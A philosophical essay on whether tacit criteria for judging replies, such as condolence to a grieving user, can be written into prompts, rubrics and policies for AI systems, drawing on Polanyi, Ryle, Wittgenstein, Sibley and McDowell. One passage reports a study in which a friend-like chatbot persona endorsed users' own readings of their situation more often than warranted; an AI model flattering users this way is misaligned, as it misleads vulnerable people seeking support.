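# Whether tacit evaluation criteria can be conveyed in words, and whether more context closes the gap

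## What exactly is said to be impossible?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, and perhaps cannot state. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi brought the idea into modern philosophy in the 1950s and 1960s, and philosophers, sociologists, teachers and management theorists have argued over it since. Some tacit knowledge is about how to judge. Mathematicians agree that one proof is elegant and another clumsy, and the maintainers of a software project agree that a patch is good enough, but both groups explain their reasons poorly. A criterion is a consideration that leads to one judgment rather than another. The dispute is over whether people can convey tacit criteria in words to other people or to AI systems. It now matters in practice because developers give AI systems written instructions, grading lists and policy documents and expect the systems to judge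 by them.

A person can reliably judge which of two replies is better without having a rule that would sort new cases. Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that her father died on Tuesday, and that on Sunday she saw his call and let it ring. One reply tells her that guilt is a normal stage of grief and lists five things that may help. Another tells her that letting a call ring on a Sunday is ordinary and only looks terrible because of what came after, and asks what he usually called about. Someone who reads both replies sees at once that the list is wrong. Asked for a rule, this reader may offer "don't give a grieving person a list". But the next user, whose mother died this morning, wants a list of whom to call and in what order. "Ask about the person who died" fails with a third user, who has written that he can't bear to talk about the person who died. The reader can still judge each new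 pair of replies without trouble.

From cases like this some people draw a strong conclusion. In steps, their argument runs:

1. Human judgment fixes which reply is correct. No measurement or proof stands behind it.
2. That judgment rests on experience: losing people, comforting others badly, living among people who grieve.
3. No description contains that experience.
4. So no description conveys the criterion.

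"Description" here means text that states what makes a reply good, as opposed to showing a case that someone has already judged.

To get from 3 to 4, the argument needs a further premise, that a description conveys a criterion only if it contains the experience the criterion came from. As a general claim, that is false. A stranger can steer by a harbour chart even though it doesn't contain the years of experience spent taking the soundings. The defender therefore has to explain why describing grief or elegance is different from charting a harbour.

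Premise 1 applies widely, but it also leaves open whose judgment counts. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a definition from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, on which a domain is creative when a field of people, rather than a predetermined criterion, decides what its products are worth. Even mathematics and programming qualify, since people decide which contributions to merge and reward. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, shows why it matters which people judge. It found that a friend-like persona endorsed users' own reading of their situation more often, in a tone that stayed supportive. A majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that experts confirmed, and the raters found the personas about equally helpful. The raters made no mistake if lay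 judgment determines correctness, but if expert judgment does, then seeing at once is not the final authority, and the experts are using a category they can at least name.

### Four things "cannot" might mean

Collins (2010) complains in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* that writers on the subject slide between "is not" and "cannot". The dictionary sense of tacit knowledge covers whatever has not been expressed, while Polanyi used the term for what cannot be. Some definitions make the impossibility true by definition. For example, the *Tacit Knowledge* page on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, defines it as "knowledge that can't properly be transmitted via verbal or written instruction". That definition leaves open whether the grieving-user criterion is tacit knowledge.

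"Cannot" covers at least four claims. The people who hold a criterion may be unable to state it (the speaker's limit). It may be impossible for anyone to state it in a finite text (the text's limit). A text might state it, but a reader without the experience could not apply it (the reader's limit). Or a text could work, but be too long, take too much work or go out of date too soon for anyone to write it (the practical limit). Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for another. If an expert falls silent when a colleague asks for her rule, her silence is evidence about her own ability to state it, not about what a patient observer could write down after watching her for a month.

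Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* starts from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell", the most famous statement in the literature, which mostly concerns the speaker. An earlier paper, Polanyi (1962), *Tacit Knowing*, gives the examples of cyclists who stay upright without knowing how, or with a wrong idea of how, and people who recognise a familiar face but could only give a description that would fit millions. It reports that British police had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and that even then the picture served only as one clue among others. On Polanyi's account, we rely on the particulars (the muscular acts, the shape of a lip) while we attend to the whole, and we lose the whole if we turn our full attention to the particulars. But he also concedes that studies of movement can identify some of the acts the cyclist could not name, a point his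 followers tend to skip. He sees no contradiction, because the cyclist knew how to ride before anyone had made the study. So what one person cannot tell, another may later find out and write down. He adds that such studies always remain incomplete, for a reason that is at least partly about the learner, who must still find the knack of putting the fragments together.

Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge*, also points out a puzzle in the term, which is that the thing has to be both tacit and known. If nobody can say anything about its content, it is unclear what the person knows, but once somebody does, it is no longer tacit. He resolves this by treating it as practical knowledge that people can express only in context, by demonstration. A man may be unable to describe the cut of his raincoat in general terms and still say, with the coat in front of him, that he knows it by the way the sleeve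 meets the shoulder here. Similarly, the reader of the two replies can point to the five suggestions and say "that, just there". This tells her colleague something true about this pair, but not enough to sort the next hundred. Thornton is also wary of the stock example of chick-sexers, who after four to six weeks of training can sort 200 day-old chicks in 25 minutes with 95% accuracy and who supposedly cannot explain how. He notes that many of them learned with the help of diagrams, which they later stopped needing.

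A popular argument for a limit on what text can convey counts the things an expert weighs, but it only supports the claim that a full written account would be too long for people to use. The Substack essay *Why the Most Valuable Things You Know Are Things You Cannot Say* gives the example of an experienced pedestrian, who takes in perhaps fifty variables when crossing a road. Fifty variables make 1,225 pairs and more than 19,000 triples, and the essay argues that because language carries one proposition at a time, even a book of ten thousand pages would be unreadable and incomplete. Yet one twenty-word sentence for every pair and every triple comes to roughly 400,000 words, which is shorter than *War and Peace*. Interactions among more variables would lengthen the book enormously, but on the essay's own account the expert ignores the ones that do not matter. Nobody would consult such a book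 at the kerb, though a machine could read it. A limit on text itself would be supported by the claim that each rule needs further rules for its context and that these never end (the regress of rules, which has its own literature).

"Finite text" also needs a careful definition. A neural network that has learned to sort replies is stored on disk as a finite string of numbers. Collins asks whether a program that does the job should count as explicit knowledge when no human could execute it. If it should, then any criterion that a machine can learn has a finite text, and the claim that no finite text can state it is false. The narrower claim worth testing is that no natural-language text that a person could write and read states the criterion.

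Li (2026) gives the most ambitious recent defence in *Metis AI*, using the Greek word *metis* for practical, contextual knowledge. Li separates familiarity with a particular system, which automation can gradually absorb, from knowledge that "is destroyed by the act of formalization itself". The example is an oncologist planning treatment with a patient and a divided family. On this view, if the patient has never spoken about "quality of life", what it means to them doesn't exist until the conversation creates it, so there is nothing to write down beforehand. This directly answers the harbour chart example, because a patient changes in response to the physician's understanding, while a harbour's channels are unaffected by what the pilot knows.

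This seems right about some conversations, and it may well be right about whoever is talking to the bereaved woman, but it fits the original case badly. There, a reader who has never met the woman compares two finished replies and changes nothing by judging. The reader's criteria existed before she opened the transcript, and she will apply them to the next one. Li also treats a particular person's responsibility for such a judgment as part of the judgment, so that a physician's signed diagnosis and an algorithm's identical one are different social acts. That may be a good reason to keep a physician in charge, but it has no bearing on whether the criterion for the diagnosis can be conveyed in words.

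The classic statement of the reader's limit is Ryle (1945), *Knowing How and Knowing That*. Knowing that is knowledge of facts, and knowing how is the ability to do something well. Gilbert Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells his opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays stupidly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Giving him another fact would not help, because he would misapply that too. Ryle's examples of knowing how include knowing how to "behave at funerals", which is close to the case here. Yet he also held that it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to state why a skilled person tends to succeed. He therefore does not support the view that the criterion cannot be stated, only the view that a stupid reader may be unable to use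 the statement. Polanyi makes a similar point about teaching: every definition that ends in pointing at instances leaves a gap, which the pupil has to bridge by an intelligent effort of his own.

If that is the obstacle, its size depends on the reader. A large language model has trained on a vast body of human writing, some of it by and for the bereaved, so it is hardly in the position of Ryle's dull opponent when it reads a description of good condolence. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) tested models on judging empathic communication under four written frameworks. The models consistently approached the level of agreement among experts and were more reliable than crowdworkers. A reader with no experience of bereavement can therefore apply at least some written standards in this area, although expert agreement itself varied with how clear, complex and subjective each part of a framework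 was. Whether some part of the judgement still requires a human body is a separate question.

The effort of writing criteria down and keeping them current is the limit that gets the least philosophical attention, but it may matter most in practice. Writing about software in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) distinguishes implicit context, which one could in principle infer from other information, from tacit context, which nobody has documented and often nobody has consciously put into words. She observes that documentation is notoriously hard to create and soon obsolete. *GrowLoop* (2026), a system for evaluating open-ended conversation, is based on the view that fixed, expert-written tests assume criteria can be fully articulated, and that even successfully articulated criteria would change because the standard for human-likeness rises as AI improves. It treats this as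 a reason to keep revising the rubric. These difficulties don't show that the criteria are impossible to write down, but they do mean that someone has to keep updating them.

Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit, and his three kinds do not correspond one-to-one to these limits. Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated because of how people happen to relate to one another. A baker's way of kneading dough was relational until the developers of a bread-making machine made it explicit and built it into the machine. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, is held in the body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. For example, everyone follows the rule "Do not walk too close to others in the street", but how close is too close changes with the circumstances in ways nobody could list exhaustively. Collins thinks only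 the collective kind cannot be made explicit for the foreseeable future, because a machine would first have to become socialised.

The judgment about the two replies probably mixes all three kinds. Collins also remarks that a learner's experience is much the same whichever kind she is acquiring, which weakens much of the testimony on the subject. A person would say "I just see it" whether the criterion was impossible to put into words or nobody had ever asked her about it.

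### Recognising and producing

Cycling is an ability to do something, while telling which of two replies is better is an ability to recognise something. A person can recognise a good reply without being able to produce one, and the reader who rejects the list might be unable to write the other reply herself. Polanyi nonetheless thought the two kinds of ability shared a structure, and Ryle observed that it takes intelligence both to make jokes and to see them. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) denies that any rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea, and also denies that there are firm rules for verifying a proposed solution. One can accept the first denial and reject the second, because a program that checks formal proofs follows firm rules throughout but has no method for discovering a proof.

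The argument about the grieving user concerns recognition, so evidence from bodily performance bears on it only weakly. Recognition is also more useful to a developer than performance. A system that can tell good replies from bad ones can draft twenty and keep the best, and a developer can use its judgments to train another system to write replies.

### How an AI system receives a standard

A developer can give an AI system a standard in several ways. A prompt is text that the system reads before it acts, and may ask for a kind reply. A rubric is a written list of criteria, sometimes weighted, that the system or a second model uses to grade work. A policy text, which some developers call a constitution, sets out principles for many situations. Exemplars are judged cases, such as the two replies about the missed call with a note of which one people preferred. In training on judgments, people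 compare many outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Nobody has to say what the choices had in common. Developers then use the reward model's scores to train the system that writes the replies. Where a program can check the output, as when code must pass its tests, developers can train the system using those checks.

*ComPASS* (2026), a project on chatbot companionship, gives an example of a description in this area, a five-level empathy rubric. The top mark goes to a reply that finds the user's "deep emotional core" and matches the intensity of the feeling. A reply that names the right category of emotion in a "rather polite and standardized manner" gets a 3, and one that is stiff and eager to lecture gets a 2. The five suggestions for the bereaved woman would presumably score 2 or 3, so the rubric sorts this pair correctly. But it uses words like "warm" and "appropriate",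 which leave much of the judgment to whoever applies them.

The numbered argument covers prompts, rubrics and policies made up of descriptions. It does not cover exemplars, even those included in a prompt, because they are text but do not state what makes a reply good. Training on judgments is even more clearly outside its scope. Even if no description conveys the criterion, then, an AI system could still acquire it, and it is a mistake to conclude that no prompt can convey it.

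Comparing these routes also gives a way to measure what descriptions leave out. Spangher and colleagues predict people's choices once from the best written criteria and automatic checks they can find, and once with a model trained directly on the texts and the choices. They call the trained model's advantage the articulability gap, not tacit knowledge. They write that they have ruled out several competing explanations for the gap but have not positively established that it measures what Polanyi and Collins described.

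## Can a written rule settle how it is to be applied?

The gap that Spangher and colleagues measure depends on which written criteria people have found so far, and better criteria may narrow it. The regress of rules is an argument meant to show that no written criteria could ever be enough. A rule covers many cases without naming them, so its reader has to decide whether a given case is one of them. Someone can write a second rule for deciding that, but the reader then has to apply that rule too. Kant, Ryle and Wittgenstein each gave a version of this argument, for different purposes.

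Kant, in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), defines the power of judgment as the capacity to tell whether something falls under a given rule. He argues that logic cannot give general instructions for doing this, because any instruction would be another rule that takes judgment to apply. He concludes that judgment is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. A doctor, judge or statesman, he says, may know many excellent rules, perhaps well enough to lecture on them, and still apply them badly. Such a person may lack the talent, a defect that Kant calls stupidity in a footnote and thinks incurable, or may have had too little training through examples and practical work. But if examples and practical work can train judgment, his claim that nobody can teach it only means that nobody can teach it by handing over rules. His evidence that some cases are incurable is that one often meets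 learned people who cannot apply their own science.

Ryle used the regress against the theory that an action is intelligent because the agent first considers a proposition about how to do it. But considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly. A chess player, for example, can call to mind a maxim that has nothing to do with the position. If her considering had to get its intelligence from an earlier act of considering, no intelligent act could ever begin. Ryle finds another regress between the maxim and the move. Something has to get the player from one to the other, and it must both understand maxims and move pieces. Because the theory treats understanding and acting as separate, this intermediary has to be divided into a part that understands, a part that acts and a part that joins them, and the joining part then has to be divided in the same way.

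His clearest case comes from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this extra sentence and still does not see it. The teacher can then add that if the premises and the extra sentence are all true, so is the conclusion, and can go on adding such sentences forever. The pupil lacks the ability to infer one sentence from others, and each addition only gives him more sentences to infer from.

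Philosophers still disagree about how much Ryle's regress argument proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the argument's premises, and one of them, that a person must contemplate a proposition in order to use it, looks false. Carl Ginet gives the counterexample of someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door, using her knowledge that it opens that way without putting it to herself in words. Jason Stanley adds that if using knowledge of a fact were always a further act requiring know-how, then using know-how would also be a further act, and Ryle's own view would lead to a regress. Brian Weatherson's version of the argument avoids Ginet's objection. Someone who knows ten maxims may apply the right one or the wrong one without contemplating any of them, and can do even that intelligently or stupidly.

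The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* defends him by arguing that by "knowledge-that" he meant considering recipes and other instructions to guide one's actions. On that reading, the example of the woman at the door supports him, since she consults nothing. It is also the reading that matters here, because a prompt or a rubric is a recipe in this sense. Both camps can accept that a person eventually acts on what she knows without looking anything up.

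### Three steps with one rule

Suppose a developer instructs a chatbot to be supportive, not patronising, and the bereaved woman writes to it about her father's call. The reply with the five suggestions could easily be an attempt to follow this instruction, since suggestions are a kind of support. So the developer adds a rule for applying the first, under which a reply is patronising if it tells the user what she already knows or explains her own feelings to her. The line about guilt being a normal stage of grief is patronising under this rule. But so is the better reply, because the woman already knows that people let calls ring on Sundays.

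The developer therefore adds that telling a user what she already knows is not patronising when it answers a doubt her message expresses or implies. The better reply now passes because it answers her doubt about whether letting the call ring was a terrible thing to do. But someone who likes the list can argue that her message implies a doubt about whether her guilt is normal, which the list's opening line answers.

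A third addition might be that a message implies a doubt if its details would otherwise be pointless. She mentioned that it was Sunday and that she saw the call. A good reader will notice that these details are about what she did and conclude that she is asking about that, but a poor reader will think a worry about her feelings explains them perfectly well. A fourth rule, on what makes a detail pointless, is unlikely to help him.

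The developer could keep adding rules, and applying each one would still take judgment. But her rules have replaced "Is this patronising?" with an easier question, "why did she mention that?", which people answer whenever they read a letter. The regress shows that some judgment is always needed. To support the claim that no description conveys the criterion, it would also have to show that this judgment never gets easier, and nothing in Kant or Ryle shows that.

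A rule like "Never give a list" is easy to apply because it leaves almost nothing to judge, but it is wrong for the user who wants a list. The developer has to make her rules easier to apply without making them wrong, and she finds out by trying whether she can do that for a given standard.

### Adding two

Arithmetic looks like the place where rules do settle their own application. Kant made an exception for mathematics, as a science that can supply the case along with the rule. Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, took the exception away. He imagines a pupil who has learned to write out number series on command, and whose teachers have checked his work up to 1,000. They now ask him to continue the series "+2" beyond that, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When they protest, he answers that he thought this was what they wanted, and that he went on in the same way.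 Going over the old examples is useless, because his way of continuing fits every one of them. He behaves as if the order had been:

- after a number *n* below 1,000, write *n* + 2;
- after a number *n* from 1,000 up to 2,000, write *n* + 4, and so on.

The same trick works on any finite set of examples, because one can always write a rule that matches the ordinary one on those examples and differs on a case outside the set.

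The teacher will insist that she meant the pupil to write 1,002 after 1,000. In a sense she did, since she would have said so if asked. But she did not think of that step when she gave the order, let alone of the step from 100,034 to 100,036. If she replies that she had a general formula in mind, that raises the question of what follows from the formula at 1,000. The result is a paradox. Whatever the pupil writes accords with the rule on some interpretation and conflicts with it on another, so there seems to be neither accord nor conflict. Giving him an interpretation does not help, because every interpretation "hangs in the air together with what it interprets".

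Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) turns this into a sceptical argument about meaning. A person who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should have answered 5 to be consistent with her past use. All her past sums fit both functions. Kripke argues that her dispositions do not refute the sceptic, because they are finite, include dispositions to make mistakes, and bear on what she will answer rather than what she should answer. The sceptic concludes that no fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. On Kripke's reading, all that remains is that a community counts her as adding as long as her answers agree with its own.

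Many readers of Wittgenstein reject this, with good textual support. Right after stating the paradox, Wittgenstein calls it a misunderstanding. He says there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what people call following the rule or going against it, from one case to the next. For example, a traveller follows a signpost because she has been trained to react to it in a certain way, and because there is a custom of following signposts.

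Whether Kripke's sceptic or his critics are right makes little difference to the argument about the grieving user. If the sceptic is right, nothing finite determines how to apply a rule to the next case. A lifetime of losing people and comforting them is as finite as a rubric, so the experience that was supposed to supply what the text lacks would leave the next case just as open. If the critics are right, people do grasp rules, and the paradox gives no reason to think they cannot grasp one from a page. In any case, Kripke is asking what makes 1002 the correct answer, while a teacher or developer wants to know whether the pupil or model will give it.

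The regress therefore proves too much as an argument against written standards. It applies to "add two" exactly as it applies to "be supportive, not patronising". If it showed that no text can convey a standard for condolence, it would also show that no text can convey addition, and schools teach addition to nearly everyone. Schools surely do not teach it to beginners in words. Wittgenstein remarks that he would explain "same" to a French speaker with a French word, but would teach a person who lacked the concept by examples and exercises. But pupils who have done the exercises go on to learn compound interest from a page of text, and the regress applies to that page too.

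Wittgenstein also rejects the idea that the teacher keeps something back. When he teaches a pupil by examples, he writes, "I do not communicate less to him than I know myself". An imagined critic complains that the pupil has to guess the essential thing, and he answers that he gives the pupil every explanation he can give himself, and that his own reasons soon run out too. The regress therefore gives no reason to believe that an expert has a further part of the rule inside her that she can't express, though people who cite it in support of tacit knowledge often talk as if she did. Even if she had that part and could recite it to herself, she would still have to apply it.

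The defender can still answer that condolence is not like arithmetic. Wittgenstein would agree, although the difference he describes has nothing to do with the regress. Mathematicians do not quarrel over whether somebody followed a rule, and people with normal vision agree about colours, but there is generally no such agreement about whether an expression of feeling is genuine. One observer may be certain that a man is not pretending while another is not, and neither can prove anything. Wittgenstein still thinks that some people judge better than others and predict more accurately. They learn this through experience rather than from a course, sometimes with the right tip from a teacher. There are also rules, but they form no system, and "only experienced people can apply them rightly". Wittgenstein himself might recognise a genuine loving look and be unable to describe how it differs from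 a pretended one.

These remarks are closer to the case of the grieving user than anything in the book about number series, and they are the best support the defender will find there. But quoting them would not be enough, because they are observations about people, and evidence could overturn them. One can investigate how far people agree about condolence, and how much experience someone needs before he can apply the rules well. The loving look is also a different kind of case, because recognising it depends on subtleties of glance, gesture and tone, while the person comparing two typed replies has everything she is judging in front of her in words.

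### Know-how as knowledge of a fact

If a reader needs know-how to apply a rule, perhaps that know-how is itself knowledge of a fact, which someone could write down. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defend this view of know-how as factual knowledge in *Knowing How* (2001). On their account, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. But she can know this and still fall off. Rusu (2025) observes in *Practical Modes of Presentation* that knowing you should kick the ball in a certain way is not always knowing how to score. Similarly, an instructor can point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner that she could swim in that way too, and the beginner can believe it and still be unable to swim.

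Stanley and Williamson therefore add that she must know the fact under a practical mode of presentation. A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. Somebody at the side of the pool can know the same fact about a stroke as the swimmer does, but the onlooker thinks of the stroke as what that swimmer is doing, while the swimmer thinks of it in the practical way that guides her arms.

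Critics suspect that this device assumes the ability it was meant to explain. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it does not solve the problem, and Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, finds no reason to take the whole proposal seriously. Stanley later tried to do without the device by requiring the swimmer to know that this is a way she can swim with her body as it is now. Glick also has a counterexample to that version, in which Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory and forgets how she swims. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present physical state, but she would still drown if someone threw her into the water.

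Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that all know-how is knowledge of facts, it does not follow that a text can pass it on. The swimming instructor can state the relevant fact by saying "That is a way in which you could swim," and the beginner will understand the sentence, but she will not get the practical way of thinking from it.

Carlotta Pavese's version of the view gives a better idea of when a text could convey know-how. She models practical ways of thinking on computer programs. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a particular system can execute, and combines them in ways the system can also execute. Thinking of a task practically means representing it through instructions one can carry out. If that is right, a text can convey know-how in full, but only to a reader who can already perform the elementary operations, which the beginner in the pool cannot.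 For choosing between the two replies to the bereaved woman, these operations are things like noticing what a message leaves unsaid, or telling a question about an act from a question about a feeling. Anyone who reads well can already do much of this. Some critics of intellectualism argue that skilled movement depends on motor representations that are not conceptual at all. That may be why nobody learns to swim from a manual, but it has no obvious bearing on a choice between two finished texts.

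### How much text a reader needs

The regress does establish that a text needs a reader who can already apply it. The harbour chart, for example, is useless to someone who has never learned that the small numbers are depths. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives the example of a bed from IKEA. Someone assembling one for the first time will probably follow the instructions, while a very handy person may work it out without them. We could add a third person who does not know what a dowel is and needs the instructions explained. The bed and the standard for building it properly are the same for all three, but the amount of text needed to convey the job depends on which of them will read it.

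The original argument did not mention a reader. Adding a reader makes it a claim about a particular kind of reader, so the evidence has to come from readers of that kind. Ryle's example of the stupid chess player therefore supports the claim only for people like that player.

Ryle thought written rules were of some use, but only after people had learned the practice they describe. People could cook before Mrs Beeton, the Victorian author of a famous household manual, extracted recipes from what they did. As Ryle put it, "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." He thought such rules, which he called "banisters for toddlers", helped only the half-trained, since someone with no training cannot apply them and a master does not need them.

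A large language model does not fit this scheme well. Kumar and colleagues' models could judge empathy by four written frameworks, so a model may already be able to apply many standards of condolence, including several that conflict. If so, its developer's task is more to indicate which standard she wants than to teach it a skill. "Be supportive, not patronising" may be too short for that, because a model can follow it in several ways, each of which somebody would call correct. The three additions about the woman's message narrowed the choice. How many more the developer would need depends on the model and on whether a word like "patronising", which both describes and condemns a reply, can be explained in other terms.

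## Can words like "elegant" or "cruel" be defined by a checklist?

Philosophers say that words like "patronising", "cruel", "tactful" and "elegant" express thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. Several have argued that no such word can be replaced by a checklist of features that a reader could identify without making the evaluation. A developer would like to have such a checklist because even a reader with no sense of cruelty or elegance could use it.

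### Grace and garishness

*Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley, 1959) argues that no list of plain features is enough to establish that a word about beauty or style applies. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can tell that a painting uses mostly pale blues and greens. Telling that it is serene or lacks balance also takes taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice things rather than a set of preferences. He accepts that aesthetic qualities depend on plainer features. A vase may be delicate because of its pastel shades and curving lines, and it is fair to ask which features make it so.

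He compares "delicate" with words that have looser and looser definitions. Four equal sides and four right angles make a square. "Intelligent" has no such definition, but there is an open list of relevant abilities. Each counts only in a person's favour, and someone with enough of them is undeniably intelligent. Offer and acceptance are enough to make a contract if there is nothing like fraud or duress to void it. But no list of features is enough to make something delicate, even if exceptions like these are allowed. A friend can tell us that the vase in the next room is pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled, and add as much detail as he likes, but we may still wonder whether it is delicate. It might be insipid, since insipid things typically have almost the same features. A colour that makes one picture delicate can also spoil another.

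Sibley does allow a checklist to rule things out. A painting with only one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a pale fawn ground cannot be garish. He also admits a few exceptions where we may be able to apply the word from a description alone, such as calling a face ugly when it has one eye missing, the other red and rheumy, and a nose covered in warts.

His examples make it plausible that nobody will find a short checklist for "delicate". But he also claims that the trouble is neither a poor vocabulary nor extreme complexity. His evidence is that a slight change to an object can determine whether it is delicate. A strict rule can be just as sensitive. "Prime" has an exact definition, yet adding one to any prime number above 2 gives a number that is not prime. We would also still wonder about the vase if delicacy followed a very long rule that nobody had written down.

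Sibley imagines a man without taste who hides this by working out rules from what other people call delicate. The man often says the right thing, but Sibley insists that he is guessing rather than seeing the delicacy, and that a small change in the object could make his rules fail at any time. That may be a good reason not to praise his taste. But someone who only wants objects sorted correctly will care more about how often the rules would fail, which is an empirical question.

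Much of the rest of Sibley's paper is about how critics, largely by talking, help other people see what they see. A critic points out a dark mass in the corner, or calls the drawing nervous and delicate. She says that the light shimmers, or asks how flat the picture would have fallen with a lighter yellow. If one metaphor fails, she tries another. On Sibley's view, words can convey an aesthetic judgment to someone who can see the picture and already has some sensitivity, but a list of conditions cannot replace looking at it.

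### Kindness and cruelty

*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) takes a similar view of ethics. A kind person reliably sees what kindness requires, and this takes more than concern for people's feelings. Sometimes what matters is that somebody has a right, even though respecting it will upset somebody else. The kind person has to see which fact matters in each case, and McDowell thinks no set of rules could do this for her. However subtle the rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes strike her as wrong, even if she hadn't changed her mind about anything.

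He does not try to prove this, but relies on Aristotle's remark that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and on the claim that a complete code should seem implausible "to an unprejudiced eye". He uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil continuing the series "+2" to answer the objection that a person who judges consistently must be following a principle that someone could formulate. If even continuing a number series depends on a shared human sense of what counts as going on in the same way, judgments of kindness are no worse for obviously depending on it too. This removes one reason to think that there must be a code, but it doesn't show that there is none.

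McDowell's essay *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) applies the idea to thick concepts. He argues that, however many cruel acts we list, there may be no way to group just those acts together in non-evaluative terms. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of the evaluative. McDowell is arguing against an analysis that *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* finds in the philosophers Charles Stevenson and Richard Hare. On their analysis, calling an act cruel means saying that it has certain purely descriptive qualities and that you disapprove of it because of them. If this were right, someone who cared nothing about cruelty could learn those qualities and sort acts as well as anyone.

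Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes an illustration from Margaret Little. It can be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone who is easily hurt, or leave somebody off a guest list by mistake, but the pain a doctor inflicts during a spinal tap is not cruel. Defining cruelty as causing pain is therefore too broad. Defining it as causing pain without the sufferer's consent is also too broad, because it would make vaccinating a baby cruel. "Causes unnecessary pain" is better, but deciding whether the pain was necessary requires judging whether its purpose was worth it, which is an evaluation.

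McDowell only says that there may be no such grouping. Väyrynen finds no direct argument in the literature that evaluative words are shapeless. The strongest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that they are shapeless for all we know. He also argues that the difficulty isn't specific to values, because "horse", "red" and "painful" are just as hard to define without terms that presuppose them. This makes it more believable that "cruel" has no checklist, but also less worrying, since people routinely give and follow instructions about horses.

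### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy's moral particularism gives another reason to doubt checklists. He holds that a feature which counts in favour of an action in one case can count against it in another. One of the examples in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* is returning what one has borrowed. Suppose Anna has borrowed a drill from Ben. The fact that she got it from him is a reason to give it back to him. If she then learns that he stole it from a neighbour, the same fact counts against giving it back to him, because she would be returning it to a thief.

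A generalist, who thinks moral judgment depends on principles, will add an exception: return what you borrow unless the lender stole it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes the same repair to the rule against killing, with an exception for self-defence. But suppose Ben took the drill from the shed of a neighbour who had borrowed it from him and refused for a year to give it back. Anna has to judge whether that was stealing before she can apply the exception. Particularists expect further exceptions to run into the same problem. Berker's *Particular Reasons* states their view as the claim that no finite number of finite, exceptionless principles could capture all moral truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a more cautious version, which allows that some principles may be true but treats them as crutches that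 a morally sensitive person would not need.

Reversals alone do not support the bolder claim. A staircase light often has a switch at each end. Flicking the top switch turns the light on if it was off and off if it was on, so the same act can have opposite effects, yet one sentence describes the whole arrangement. Similarly, a list of suggestions is wrong for the woman whose father died on Tuesday and right for the user who wants to know whom to call first, but the rule "give a list to someone who asks what to do" covers both cases. The particularist must also claim that the exceptions never run out. A long history of failed attempts to repair such rules would be some evidence for that, though it is hard to tell from past failures whether the next repair will fail too.

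### The argument from learning

If "cruel" or "right" followed no pattern at all, it would be a mystery how anybody learned to use the word. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, turn this into an objection to particularism. They start from the way descriptive facts move our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. We learn that she had to break it to save a life, and decide that she was right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and go back to our first opinion. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs the argument they build on such cases, which runs roughly as follows:

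1. People learn a moral word from a limited number of cases.
2. They then apply it correctly to cases they have never met.
3. They cannot have learned those cases one by one, so they must have picked up something that the cases have in common.
4. What the cases have in common must show up in the natural facts, because a moral word applies to an act because of what the act is like.
5. So there is a natural pattern in the acts that the word covers.

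The pattern may be very complicated. Wittgenstein held that games share no single feature, only overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that games still share a disjunctive feature. If some games have feature F1, others F2 and the rest F3, they all have F1 or F2 or F3. This shared feature is more than a list of games, because a new game can have it too.

They support step 4 by appealing to how people argue. We expect a defender of abortion to explain why she opposes infanticide, and we ask someone who opposes contraception as unnatural why he doesn't oppose spectacles. In both cases we assume that a moral difference requires a natural difference. If right acts had nothing natural in common, it would be incredible that we apply the word "right" so consistently.

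Particularists mostly attack step 3. Dancy's *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) accepts that critics have found something to explain, but denies that learning from instances requires a kind of similarity that only a generalist can accept. Tsu reports that Dancy draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose subjects were quicker to identify a robin as a bird than to identify a penguin as one. On her theory, people learn what typical birds are like, and need not have found anything that all birds share. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests a related answer, since someone who knows what birds are will infer that a bird called Tweety flies, then withdraw the inference on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Jay Garfield argues that if the common pattern is enormously complex, our limited minds could hardly have learned it.

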